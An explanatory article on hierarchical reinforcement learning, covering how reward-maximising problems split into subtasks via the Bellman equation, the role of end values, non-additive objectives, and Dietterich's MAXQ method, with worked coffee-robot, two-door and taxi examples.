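# Splitting reward maximisation into subtasks, and how the specification of a task sets an agent's objective

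## What is a reward-maximising problem, and what is a subtask of one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn to act from numerical rewards. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it over time, such as a robot, a chess program, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The agent receives a reward after each step, and its goal is to maximise the expected total reward. The basic solution methods date back to the 1950s, and economists, control engineers and neuroscientists use much the same model.

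Large reward-maximising problems are hard to solve in one piece, so people try to break them up. Can a designer always split such a problem into smaller ones that the agent solves in turn, and what rewards must each one give so that their solutions together form the best solution to the whole problem? When a designer turns a task into rewards, what task does the agent then have, and is having many tasks any different from having one bigger task? The answers depend on a few definitions, and a robot that delivers coffee can illustrate nearly all of them.

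### The loop of observation, action and reward

The robot starts in a corridor with an empty gripper, and someone in the lab wants coffee. At each step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image or a position reading, and chooses an action. The world then changes, and the robot receives a reward and a new observation. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) describes this loop in neutral terms because each discipline has its own. Psychologists speak of an organism with stimuli and responses, while control engineers speak of a controller and a plant. Sutton uses "world" to mean everything that is not the agent, and he includes the source of the reward because the agent has no direct control over it.

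The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a payoff rule, usually called the reward function, that sets which reward follows which event. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that matters for the future. For example, it matters that a robot is in the kitchen and whether it is holding a cup, but not how it got there. Real robots seldom observe the full state. An agent that doesn't has only its history of rewards, observations and past actions to rely on, according to *Decision Processes*, part of artint.info's online AI textbook.

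Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, −1 for picking up a cup, and +10 for putting the cup down in the lab. Two routes lead from the kitchen to the lab. The long route takes two moves and is safe. The short cut takes one move through a crowded room, but the robot spills the coffee 3 times in 10. If it spills the coffee, the run ends with no further reward.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation, for instance "fetch a cup, then take the long way". Under that policy the rewards are −1, −1, −1, −1 and +10, which makes 6. The total of the rewards is the return. Usually a discount shrinks the later ones:

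G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot's return drops from 6 to about 3.12, mostly because the reward of 10 comes at the fifth step and so counts for only 6.56.

Without discounting, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, which makes a stream of 1s look as good as a stream of 100s. Discounting also makes sooner better than later. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 under a discount of 0.99, which is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. He also interprets the discount γ as a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step. A robot with γ = 0.9 then behaves as if it had about ten steps left. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic and maximises only the next reward. If the coffee robot can also stand still for a reward of 0, a myopic version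 of it never leaves the corridor, because the first move gives a reward of −1 and the reward of 10 comes too late to affect its choice.

An episode is a run of steps after which the environment resets. In the coffee example, it ends when the robot puts the cup down in the lab or spills the coffee. The horizon is how many future steps the agent takes into account. One machine may need several horizons, as the delivery robot in artint.info's *Agent Design Space* does. The module that keeps that robot upright plans as if it will run forever. The coffee delivery ends after a number of steps that isn't known in advance. A plan for the next few hours covers a fixed number of steps.

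### The value of a state

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onward, under a given policy or, where so stated, under the best one. For the coffee robot it is easiest to begin at the end and work backwards, with γ = 0.9:

| Where the robot is | Best next action | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, with cup | Put the cup down | 10 |
| Halfway along the long route, with cup | Move to the lab | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
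| Kitchen, with cup | Take the long way | −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 |
| Kitchen, empty gripper | Pick up a cup | −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58 |
| Corridor, empty gripper | Move to the kitchen | −1 + 0.9 × 4.58 = 3.12 |

The agent has a real choice only when it is in the kitchen with a cup in hand. There, the short cut is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 5.3 and the long way is worth 6.2, so the long way is better.

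Each row of the table is an instance of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. P is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and R is the reward for that transition. The value of a state is the most that any action can be expected to give, counting the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With this equation, there is no need to compare whole policies. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, roughly 10⁶⁰, but solving the equation only requires comparing the four moves in each of the hundred squares, repeatedly, until the values settle.

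The repetition matters when a process can return to earlier states, because there is then no last step to start from. In an example on artint.info, Sam is either healthy or sick and chooses each weekend whether to party or relax. Partying brings the larger reward that weekend (10 against 7 when healthy, 2 against 0 when sick), but it makes sickness more likely afterwards. The calculation starts with a guess of zero for both states, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation to get better ones, and repeats. With a discount of 0.8, the values settle at 35.71 for healthy and 23.81 for sick. The best policy picks the action with the highest value, which may not be the one with the largest immediate reward. Here, that means partying when healthy and relaxing when sick, even though relaxing while sick earns nothing that weekend.

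### The designer and the agent

In practice a person writes the payoff rule, and Murphy is explicit that the designer also chooses the discount. The designer of the coffee robot probably wants something like "bring a hot, full cup to whoever ordered it", but the rule she wrote gives a reward of 10 when the robot puts a cup down in the lab. The rule doesn't mention temperature or who ordered the coffee. A robot that delivers a cold cup gets the same 10, and it can't tell that she wanted something else, because it receives only observations and rewards.

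Rewards are at least a flexible way to specify tasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) lists goals of achievement ("land this airplane"), of prevention (don't hit any other airplanes) and of maintenance (keep air-traffic control running as long as possible). A designer who can only name a target state cannot express maintenance goals, as Sutton points out, or specify how much risk is worth taking to reach that state faster. The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Even if it is true, someone still has to find the right reward function for each task.

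Writers place the boundary between agent and environment differently. Sutton has the reward come from the world. In Murphy's general picture, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal it holds, although he switches to rewards from the environment when he defines the Markov decision process. The difference matters less for the designer's role than it may seem, because moving the calculation inside the robot does not bring the rule any closer to what the designer meant.

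### What a subtask is

A subtask is a stretch of behaviour with its own starting condition, stopping rule and payoff rule. "Fetch a cup" can start whenever the robot's gripper is empty, and it stops once the gripper holds a cup. Its payoff can have two parts, a partial reward and an end value. The partial reward is what the robot earns under the original payoff rule while the subtask runs, here −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The end value is an amount the designer adds for the state in which the subtask stops.

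Dietterich's formal definition of a subtask is similar. It consists of a test that classifies every state as active or terminal, a list of permitted actions (which may include calls to other subtasks), and a "pseudo-reward" for each way of ending. The pseudo-reward is typically 0 for ending where the designer wanted and negative for ending anywhere else. Dietterich admits that the programmer has to guess how desirable the different end states are, and that this can be difficult.

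Dietterich's example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to one of the four. The reward is −1 for each action, 20 for a successful delivery, and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger. Dietterich divides the task into two subtasks, Get and Put. Each calls another subtask, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a named place and ends when it arrives.

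An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop following it. It is similar to a subtask but doesn't need its own payoff rule. The same terms also apply to language models with little change. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), a step is one turn, an action is one interaction such as a tool call with its arguments, and a subgoal is a piece of text that normally takes several actions to complete. Consecutive turns under the same subgoal form a "temporal segment". The formula for the return is the same as in the coffee robot example.

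### Three ways to divide a problem

People use "splitting a problem" for quite different operations, and results about one of them need not hold for the others.

A problem can be split **by stretches of time**. The robot's run, for example, splits at the moment the robot has the cup. Fetching the cup brings −1.9. Carrying and delivering it is worth 6.2 measured from the kitchen, or 5.02 measured from the start, after two steps of discounting. The two parts add up to 3.12, the value of the whole run. The taxi's job splits into Get and Put in the same way.

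**The reward can also be split into components** by grouping rewards according to what they are for, without dividing the run. After discounting, the penalties for moving and gripping total −3.44 and the reward for delivery is 6.56, which again add up to 3.12. Every action the robot takes affects both components at once.

Reward maximisation can be split into separate tasks given one after another. A robot might deliver coffee in the morning and parcels after lunch, perhaps in another building, with a different payoff rule for each job. Murphy reserves the term "multi-task" for cases where the whole decision process can change, including both the rewards and how the world works. He distinguishes this from an agent with several goals in one world. A video game that generates a new level for every episode is a mild case, because the player meets a sequence of related decision processes. Separate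 tasks have no overall total reward until someone decides how to add them together.

The sums for time and for components are both 3.12 because the robot behaves the same way in each. The arithmetic above doesn't show whether the robot would still choose that behaviour if it worked on the pieces separately, which is a harder question.

### Why anyone splits a problem

Splitting a problem into subtasks cannot raise the best possible return. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, note that single actions are always enough to express the best policy. They compare subtasks to high-level programming languages, which make the finished program somewhat slower but save so much labour that most large software would not exist without them.

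Dividing a problem into subtasks saves work largely by shortening searches. In the table above, the reward of 10 in the lab had to travel back through every row before it could affect the first move. Dietterich treats the length of such paths as the main factor in how much work it takes to learn and plan in an undivided problem. Klissarov and colleagues describe how subtasks may reduce hundreds of single steps to a handful of larger decisions. A subtask can also ignore information that is irrelevant to it. The taxi problem has 500 states, but while the taxi drives to a given place, only its position on the 25 squares matters, not the passenger or the final destination.

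Subtasks are also reusable, so the taxi needs to learn Navigate only once for both Get and Put. They can provide earlier feedback as well. Many tasks have sparse rewards, meaning that the reward is zero almost everywhere, and an agent that wanders at random may go a very long time without any sign that it is on the right track. A subtask that rewards picking up the cup gives the coffee robot something to learn from at the second step, long before any coffee reaches the lab. If a delivery fails, subtasks also make it easier to find out which part went wrong.

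These savings depend on a split that suits the problem. A poor one can slow learning or lead the agent to a worse policy. Klissarov and colleagues warn that when the agent has to find the split itself, the search can take more experience and computation than solving the original problem directly. The search therefore tends to be worthwhile when the agent can reuse the parts across many tasks or has prior knowledge to draw on.

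## Can every reward-maximising problem be split into successive subtasks?

Yes, a designer can split any problem whose aim is to maximise an expected sum of rewards into successive subtasks, at any moment. Solving the subtasks gives an optimal solution to the whole problem if each subtask's objective is the reward collected during it plus the discounted value of the state in which it stops. Without that value, the combined solution is generally not optimal. Both results follow from the Bellman equation, as does the main difficulty, which is that the designer can't know the exact value of an end state without solving the rest of the problem.

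### Cutting the return

The return is a sum, so anyone can cut it in two after n steps:

G = [r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ] + γⁿ[rₙ₊₁ + γrₙ₊₂ + …]

The first bracket is the partial reward, and the second is the agent's return afterwards. This split only regroups the rewards, so it holds for any policy, however good or bad. Dietterich uses it to show that, for any fixed set of policies, the value of a task equals the expected reward from its first subroutine plus the discounted value of the state where that subroutine stops. This is true even if the number of steps the subroutine will take isn't known in advance.

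To find the best policy, we need the Bellman equation. Written more briefly than before, with E for the average over everything left to chance and s₁ for the state after one step, it is:

V(s) = max E[r₁ + γV(s₁)]

V(s₁) is itself a value under the best policy, so the same equation applies to it. Substituting once gives

V(s) = max E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂)]

and carrying on until the nth step gives

V(s) = max E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)]

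The right-hand side describes a subtask that lasts n steps and gives the agent the partial reward plus an end value of γⁿV(sₙ). An agent that solves this subtask and then acts optimally from the state it reaches gets V(s) on average, which is the most any policy can get from s.

The argument depends on the Markov property, which guarantees that the agent can still get V(sₙ) after the cut, however it reached sₙ. If the robot's earlier route affected its later chances without being recorded in the state, the end value would be wrong for some routes.

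The cut can come at an event, such as the gripper closing on a cup, instead of at a step that the designer fixes in advance. *A utility maximization problem with state constraint and non-concave technology* (2014), a paper in mathematical economics, proves the continuous-time version for every cutting time τ greater than zero. In that paper, the value of a starting stock of capital is the highest achievable sum of the utility from consumption up to τ and the discounted value of the capital left at τ.

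When no compact state holds everything that matters, the complete history of actions and perceptions can serve as the state, as in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). The article presents AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment, and begins with the simpler case in which the agent knows all the probabilities. The recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation, with histories in place of states, so the problem can always be split. The split may not be much use, though, because a complete history occurs at most once in the agent's life, so an end value worked out for one history never comes up again.

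### Two doors

Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors. Door A gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state worth 2, while door B gives a reward of 3 and leads to a state worth 10. Future rewards are not discounted.

| Door | Partial reward | End value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 13 |

If the first subtask gives only the partial reward, the agent takes door A and finishes with 7, whereas adding the end values leads it to take door B and finish with 13. The next subtask can't make up the difference, because even an agent that does everything right behind door A gets only 2 more.

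The designer doesn't need the exact end values to get this choice right. The reward at door A is larger by 2, so the agent chooses door B whenever her estimate for the state behind B is more than 2 above her estimate for the state behind A. The true gap is 8, but the agent would still choose correctly if she estimated the states behind A and B at 0 and 3, or at 100 and 103. The choice is certain to be correct if each estimate is off by less than 3.

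Only the gap matters here because both doors take one step. Once subtasks can last for different lengths of time, or can fail, the size of the end value matters too. Suppose the coffee robot is in the kitchen with a cup, and its subtask stops when it reaches the lab or spills the coffee. Standing in the lab with the cup has end value E, and a spill has end value 0. With γ = 0.9, the long way is worth −1.9 + 0.81E and the short cut is worth −1 + 0.63E, so the long way is better only if E is above 5. The true value of E is 10, so the long way is the right route. The robot takes it if the designer sets E at 7, but takes the short cut if she sets E at 4 or leaves it out and uses only the partial reward.

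She can also set the end values too high. If she adds 11 to both, the lab is worth 21 and a spill 11, so the gap between them is unchanged. But the robot now takes the short cut (15.2 against 15.11), because it gets the extra 11 one step earlier that way.

### When the end value drops out

An end value affects the agent's choice only if it depends on what the agent does. When it doesn't, a designer can leave it out. Hutter describes an important class of such problems, which he calls factorizable environments. In these environments, the agent's life consists of separate episodes, and what it perceives in one episode depends only on its actions in that episode. Formally, the probability of everything it perceives is a product with one factor for each episode. He shows that the same action then maximises reward both to the end of the current episode and to the end of the agent's life.

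This is the two-door problem with the same state behind both doors. The maximum reward the agent can expect from the remaining episodes is the same however the current one ends, so it doesn't affect which actions are best in the current episode. The horizon no longer matters either, as long as it extends at least to the end of the episode.

Hutter grants that the condition is too strict to cover all of AI, but he thinks it often holds in practice, where agents solve one problem after another. His examples are an agent that plays chess repeatedly and one that minimises a series of unrelated functions. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's earlier account of the model, treats repeated games of *fixed* length as a special case.

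Maximising reward in each subtask separately can fail to maximise total reward when the subtasks share a limited number of moves. Suppose a chess program will make 120 moves in its life and can play in either of two styles. The careful style wins 90% of its games and takes 60 moves per game, while the fast style wins 70% and takes 40. The careful style is better in a single game, but over the whole life it wins 1.8 games on average, against 2.1 for the fast style, which has enough moves for a third game. The moves left over are part of the state in which a game ends, and they have value because the program can use them in another game. Padding each game to 60 moves with dummy moves, as Hutter does for games of variable length, removes that value and makes the careful style best again.

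Other things can also link episodes, such as an opponent who studies the agent's previous games or a battery left half empty by a delivery. Hutter's result is also about an agent that already knows the probabilities, whereas an agent that has to learn them carries what it learns from one game into the next.

Predicting a sequence is a more extreme case, in which a subtask can be as short as a single step. In Hutter's version, the agent guesses the next bit of a binary sequence and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Say that each bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.8. After a 1, the agent should guess 1, for an expected reward of 0.8, and it gains nothing by thinking further ahead. The bits themselves are far from independent, so the steps are not separate episodes in the sense above. But the guess doesn't change the sequence, and it doesn't change what the agent finds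 out either, since the reward reveals the true bit whichever way it guessed. Every guess therefore leads to the same future, and maximising the next reward is optimal. (The same rule fails for an agent searching for the lowest value of an unknown function, where each guess decides what it learns.)

Chess is the opposite case. In Hutter's set-up, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so an agent that maximises the next reward rates all legal moves equally until the final move. He adds that an agent rewarded for the balance of pieces after each move would still play very badly if it looked only one move ahead. It would take a pawn with its queen and lose the queen on the next move. But an agent whose horizon is much longer than a typical game plays as well as one that looks ahead to the end of its life.

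A chess game can still be split in half, but the partial reward of the first twenty moves is zero, whatever the agent does. The payoff of that subtask is therefore only its end value, the value of the position at move twenty, which someone has to supply.

### Where end values come from

To work out a true end value, the designer has to know the best way to act afterwards. The 10 behind door B presupposes a solution to everything behind door B. If she had the exact value of every state, she would hardly need subtasks at all. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) makes this point about a controller that plans a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again. With the optimal value added at the end of the plan, planning one step ahead gives the same behaviour as planning a hundred. (The paper excepts cases with constraints beyond the planning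 window, because there its authors can't compute the exact value.)

If the problem has a last step, the designer can avoid this circularity by working backwards from it, as in the table for the coffee robot. Nothing follows the last step, so its end value is zero. *B-Splines for Sparse Grids* (2019) describes this method for a saver who divides wealth between bonds and consumption in each period from 0 to T. Working backwards replaces one large optimisation with T + 1 small ones. With two decisions per period and T = 40, the designer solves 41 problems with two unknowns each instead of a single problem with 82. But the designer must solve each small problem for every level of wealth the saver might have in that period.

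If a problem has no last step, the designer can start with a guess and improve it repeatedly, as in the example of Sam's weekends. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard guarantee that after n rounds of this method, the error is at most γⁿ times the error of the first guess. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce the error to at most about half a per cent of its original size.

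Inaccurate end values can greatly reduce the agent's return in the meantime. Under another bound in the same paper, an agent that picks each action by looking one step ahead loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in its values. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 20, so values that are wrong by 1 point could reduce the return by as much as 20 points. The factor is so large because the agent may repeat its mistake at every step. Looking further ahead helps because the agent then relies more on the rewards within the plan and less on the estimate at the end. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* reports that looking even a few steps ahead corrects much of the error. It therefore focuses on improving the end value rather than lengthening the plan.

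Game programs have relied on estimated end values for decades. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024) notes that the optimal value of the starting position in chess, and of most other positions, is unknown and unlikely to be calculated soon. Programs instead use a position evaluator, a function that estimates how good a position is. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this approach in both AlphaZero, which plays chess among other games, and TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s. Both search through possible moves up to a certain depth, then use the output of a trained neural network in place of the rest of the game.

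The 1996 version of TD-Gammon also used rollout. After a short search, it played the game on for a number of moves with a simple player and applied the evaluator only at the end. Rollout avoids the circle differently from working backwards, by replacing the value under the best policy, which nobody has, with the value under an ordinary policy that a computer can run. The result is usually too low for every position, but as with the two doors, the program can still choose well if the better positions score far enough above the others.

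All of this applies to a designer trying to estimate true values. Dietterich's pseudo-rewards don't have to match those values as closely, and his method achieves only what he calls recursive optimality, where each subtask is solved optimally by its own criteria but the overall solution may be suboptimal.

### When the aim is not a sum

The derivation started by splitting a sum in two, but some aims aren't sums. Suppose an agent wants to finish with at least 10 points and gets no credit for coming close. It has one choice left, between a sure 5 points and a 50% chance of 10. The gamble succeeds half the time whether the agent already has 0 points or 5, but the sure 5 guarantees success if it has 5 and failure if it has 0. An agent that maximised expected points would be indifferent, since both options are worth 5 on average. For the agent with a target, the right choice depends on the points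 it already has, which no fixed payoff for the last subtask can take into account.

*Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) describes the problem in general terms using u, the utility of a total amount of money. After a first payment r₁, a second payment r₂ adds u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁) to utility. If u is a straight line through zero, this equals u(r₂), and a person facing a series of bets can treat each as if it were the only one. But if u(x) = ln(1 + x), a first payment of $400 adds 5.99 and a second payment of $400 adds only 0.69.

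How many aims let the agent ignore what it has already earned? Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, answer this for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discount. Dynamic programming, the method of working backwards with Bellman equations, can exactly optimise an aim only if adding the same amount to two options never reverses the preference between them. The points target breaks this rule, since the agent prefers the gamble at 0 and the sure thing at 5. They prove that, among aims that respond continuously to changes in the distribution of returns, only the expected return and one other family qualify, up to rescaling. The other family is the exponential utilities:

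U = (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

R is the total reward, and λ sets the agent's attitude to risk. Negative values make it cautious, and positive values make it favour gambles. These utilities qualify because exp(λ(c + R)) equals exp(λc) × exp(λR), so the points c that the agent already holds become a common factor. With λ = −0.1, for example, the 50% chance of 10 is worth about 3.8 to the agent, so it prefers the sure 5 however many points it holds. Even these utilities lose the property when rewards are discounted.

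The split can work for many other aims if the designer adds the running total to the state. She then pays a single reward of 1 at the end if the total has reached 10, and 0 otherwise. The expected return is now the probability of reaching the target, which is an ordinary sum with one non-zero term at most. Here is the same choice with up to two rounds to play:

| Rounds left | Points held | Success after the sure 5 | Success after the gamble | Best choice |
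|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Sure 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | Sure 5 |

The numbers in the last row come from the two rows above it. Taking the sure 5 leads to the state with 5 points and one round left, where success is certain. The gamble succeeds immediately half the time and otherwise leads to the state with 0 points and one round left, which is worth 0.5.

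Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running total "stock". They credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it in 2011 and note that Kreps outlined something similar in 1977. With a discount, the stock must be rescaled at every step by the rule c′ = (c + r)/γ. Starting from zero with γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 becomes a stock of 10, because rewards at the next step count for only 0.9 each and the stock has to be on the same scale. They prove that, in problems with a finite number of steps and no discount, tracking the stock makes the split work for any expected utility, meaning the average of any function of the total. The method also works outside toy problems. They trained one agent to play the video game Pong and got it to finish with various specific scores by changing its starting stock.

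A larger state makes the problem harder. The taxi in Dietterich's example has 500 states. If it also had to track a hundred possible totals, it would have 50,000. Marthe and colleagues say that algorithms of this kind still need much more computation in practice.

Some aims can't be split into successive subtasks even if the agent tracks its running total. Suppose the agent wants the highest possible median return. With probability 0.4 it gets nothing, and otherwise it enters a room where it can take a sure 5 or a 60% chance of 10. Once inside, it should gamble, because the gamble has a median of 10. At the start, however, a plan to gamble yields 10 only 36% of the time and has a median of 0, while a plan to take the sure 5 has a median of 5. The agent has 0 points in both calculations, so tracking its total doesn't help. The best choice differs because the calculation at the start includes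 the chance of never reaching the room, which no later subtask includes.

Infinite horizons cause a different problem. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and get nothing for now. It aims to maximise the probability that its discounted return is above zero. Waiting once doesn't lower that probability, because the agent can still collect later, so with exact end values the two actions tie. But an agent that breaks the tie by waiting will wait at every step and never collect the reward. If it instead maximised its expected discounted return with γ = 0.9, it would collect at once, because waiting one step would reduce the reward's value from 1 to 0.9.

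## What is lost when each subtask is solved on its own, and can it be recovered?

An agent that solves each subtask on its own can lose return in two ways. It may end a subtask in the wrong state or too late, because the subtask's reward leaves out what happens afterwards. It may also have to finish a subtask that is no longer worthwhile. Accurate values for the states where a subtask can end prevent the first problem, and letting the agent reconsider after every step prevents the second. Both fixes require extra learning and give up some of the simplicity that made subtasks attractive.

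### Three ways to specify a subtask

The most direct way to specify a subtask is to write its policy by hand. That is how Dietterich describes options in the simple form that Sutton, Precup and Singh gave them in the late 1990s. A programmer supplies a complete policy and a stopping rule for, say, driving the taxi to the red square, and the agent only learns when to use it. (In many later methods, the agent learns the option's policy as well.)

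Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines leave more to the agent. The programmer writes a partial program, made of small controllers that call one another like subroutines. At certain points the program lists several ways to continue, and the agent learns which to take. Parr tried this on a large maze of hallways and intersections, full of obstacles. One of his controllers heads in a given direction until it meets a wall, then follows the wall sideways until it can go on or gets stuck in a corner. Another takes a step back and tries to move five steps to the side. Parr fixed these controllers in advance, so the agent only had to learn which hallway to take at each intersection and which controller to use along the way.

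In MAXQ, Dietterich's method, the programmer specifies only the permitted actions, stopping rule and pseudo-rewards for each subtask, and the agent learns the policy.

The approaches differ in what the programmer must specify. Complete policies are hard to write for realistic problems. But an option or a partial program can specify an amount of effort, such as searching a room for ten steps, so the programmer doesn't have to judge how good each end state is, whereas MAXQ requires that judgement.

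### Global, hierarchical and recursive optimality

A policy is *globally optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the given hierarchy has a higher expected return. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask maximises that subtask's own payoff, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it calls.

Dietterich shows the difference with a robot in the left of two rooms. Two doors lead to the right room, which contains the goal, and every move has a reward of −1. A subtask called Exit ends when the robot goes through either door, and the pseudo-reward is 0 whichever door it uses. Another subtask then takes the robot to the goal. Under the best policy, the state just beyond the upper door is worth −2 and the state just beyond the lower door is worth −6.

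Suppose the robot is four moves from the upper door and two from the lower one. Leaving by the upper door gives −4 − 2 = −6, and leaving by the lower door gives −2 − 6 = −8. Exit's payoff counts only the moves in the left room, so the robot takes the lower door and gets −8. This policy is recursively optimal, because each subtask is solved as well as its own payoff allows, but it isn't hierarchically optimal, because a policy made of the same two subtasks could have used the upper door and got −6.

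The best hierarchical policy in this maze is also globally optimal. That would change if the programmer had left North out of the actions permitted in Exit. A robot below the upper door could then leave only by the lower one, and −8 would be the best return the hierarchy allowed. Klissarov and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the motor control, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

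The obvious fix for the two doors is to set the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the true values of the end states. The recursively optimal policy is then globally optimal too, as the earlier result about end values implies. Dietterich credits this idea to Dean and Lin, whose algorithm finds the end values automatically. It starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, replaces the guesses with the computed values, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it solves the hierarchical problem again in every round, so it isn't always faster than solving the original problem directly. Parr's alternative was to solve each subtask under many different sets of end values and pick from the results, which Dietterich considers quite inefficient.

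In his own experiments he gave a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere but in a goal state, instead of estimating the end values. This worked well on his test problems, but he warns that it is easy to define the goal states badly. For example, suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts leaving the room as a success. From most squares, the nearest way to succeed is then through one of the doors, so the robot goes back into the left room, exits again, and never reaches the goal.

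### How MAXQ divides the value

MAXQ divides the value of each choice into the reward the agent expects during a subtask and the reward it expects afterwards:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current task, s is the state, and a is the action or smaller subtask that the agent calls next. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of a until i ends, discounted back to the start of a. If a is a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way, and so on down to single actions.

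In Dietterich's worked example, the taxi is one square south of a passenger who wants to go from the red square to the blue one. The taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick him up, seven moves to the blue square and one action to put him down. That is ten actions at −1 each, and the delivery brings 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ adds up the same value from four stored numbers:

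| Part of the job | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| The move north | −1 |
| Finishing Navigate after that move | 0 |
| Finishing Get after Navigate (the pick-up) | −1 |
| Finishing the whole job after Get | 12 |
| Total | 10 |

This sum must exclude the pseudo-rewards, because the original payoff rule never gives them to the taxi. Dietterich's algorithm therefore learns two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-rewards and determines which actions the taxi takes inside the subtask. The other includes only real rewards, and the parent task uses it to decide whether to call the subtask.

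### Why settle for recursive optimality?

The methods for options and for partial programs converge to hierarchically optimal policies, whereas MAXQ only guarantees a recursively optimal one. Dietterich accepted the weaker guarantee because it lets the agent solve each subtask without knowing what comes next. In the two-room maze, the best door depends on where the goal is, so a hierarchically optimal Exit would need different policies for different goals, while the agent can reuse a single recursively optimal policy whatever the goal.

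Ignoring the context also lets the agent ignore parts of the state, which Dietterich calls state abstraction. Without it, a hierarchy needs more memory than solving the problem undivided, or "flat". Q-learning, the standard flat method, stores a value for each of the taxi's 6 actions in each of its 500 states, which makes 3,000 values. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask keeps track of the full state, including 8,000 for Navigate's four moves and four possible targets. But Navigate can ignore the passenger, which reduces its share to 400.

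Get also reduces the number of values to store, because it always ends with the taxi at the passenger's square and the passenger inside, wherever the taxi started. The reward after Get finishes therefore depends only on where the passenger was and where he is going, so the top-level task can store 16 values for it instead of 500. With all such reductions, MAXQ needs 632 values, about a fifth as many as flat Q-learning.

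Some of these savings disappear when the designer discounts rewards. A taxi that starts far away takes longer to finish Get, and the delay reduces the value of all later rewards, so the taxi's starting square matters again. Other savings disappear when a resource links the subtasks. Dietterich considers a taxi that can run out of fuel, which ends the trip with a reward of −20. The fuel level now affects the rewards during Navigate, so Navigate must include it in its state, even though the best route to a given square is the same with a full tank as with a half-full one. In his solution, the programmer assigns the −20 to the top-level task, which also decides when to refuel.

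### The taxi experiments

Dietterich tested MAXQ on a harder version of the taxi problem. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and driven one square, the passenger changes his destination with probability 0.3. Dietterich added this rule so that the best policy would not be hierarchical. A taxi that has called Navigate for the old destination has to drive all the way there before it can call Navigate for the new one.

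He averaged 100 training runs for each method and tuned each method's settings separately. All versions of MAXQ did better than flat Q-learning at first, because the hierarchy rules out silly actions such as trying to put down a passenger who isn't in the taxi. Without state abstraction, however, MAXQ took longer than flat Q-learning to converge. With state abstraction, MAXQ reached the hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 steps. Flat Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but it kept improving until it was globally optimal, whereas MAXQ did not improve further.

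The hierarchy made learning about twice as fast and slightly lowered the final return. The speed-up seems to come mostly from ignoring irrelevant parts of the state, since dividing the task into subtasks wasn't enough by itself to beat flat learning. The lost return came entirely from the hierarchy. With no discount and one correct way for each subtask to end, the recursively optimal policy was also hierarchically optimal here, so solving the subtasks separately didn't lower the return further.

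### Reconsidering after every step

The taxi can recover the lost return by using what it learned for each subtask without having to finish one subtask before choosing another. After each move, it goes back to the top-level task, compares every path down through the subtasks, and takes the first move of the best one. If the passenger changes his mind, the taxi turns round at once. Dietterich credits the original idea to Kaelbling. In his experiment, this method raised MAXQ to globally optimal performance.

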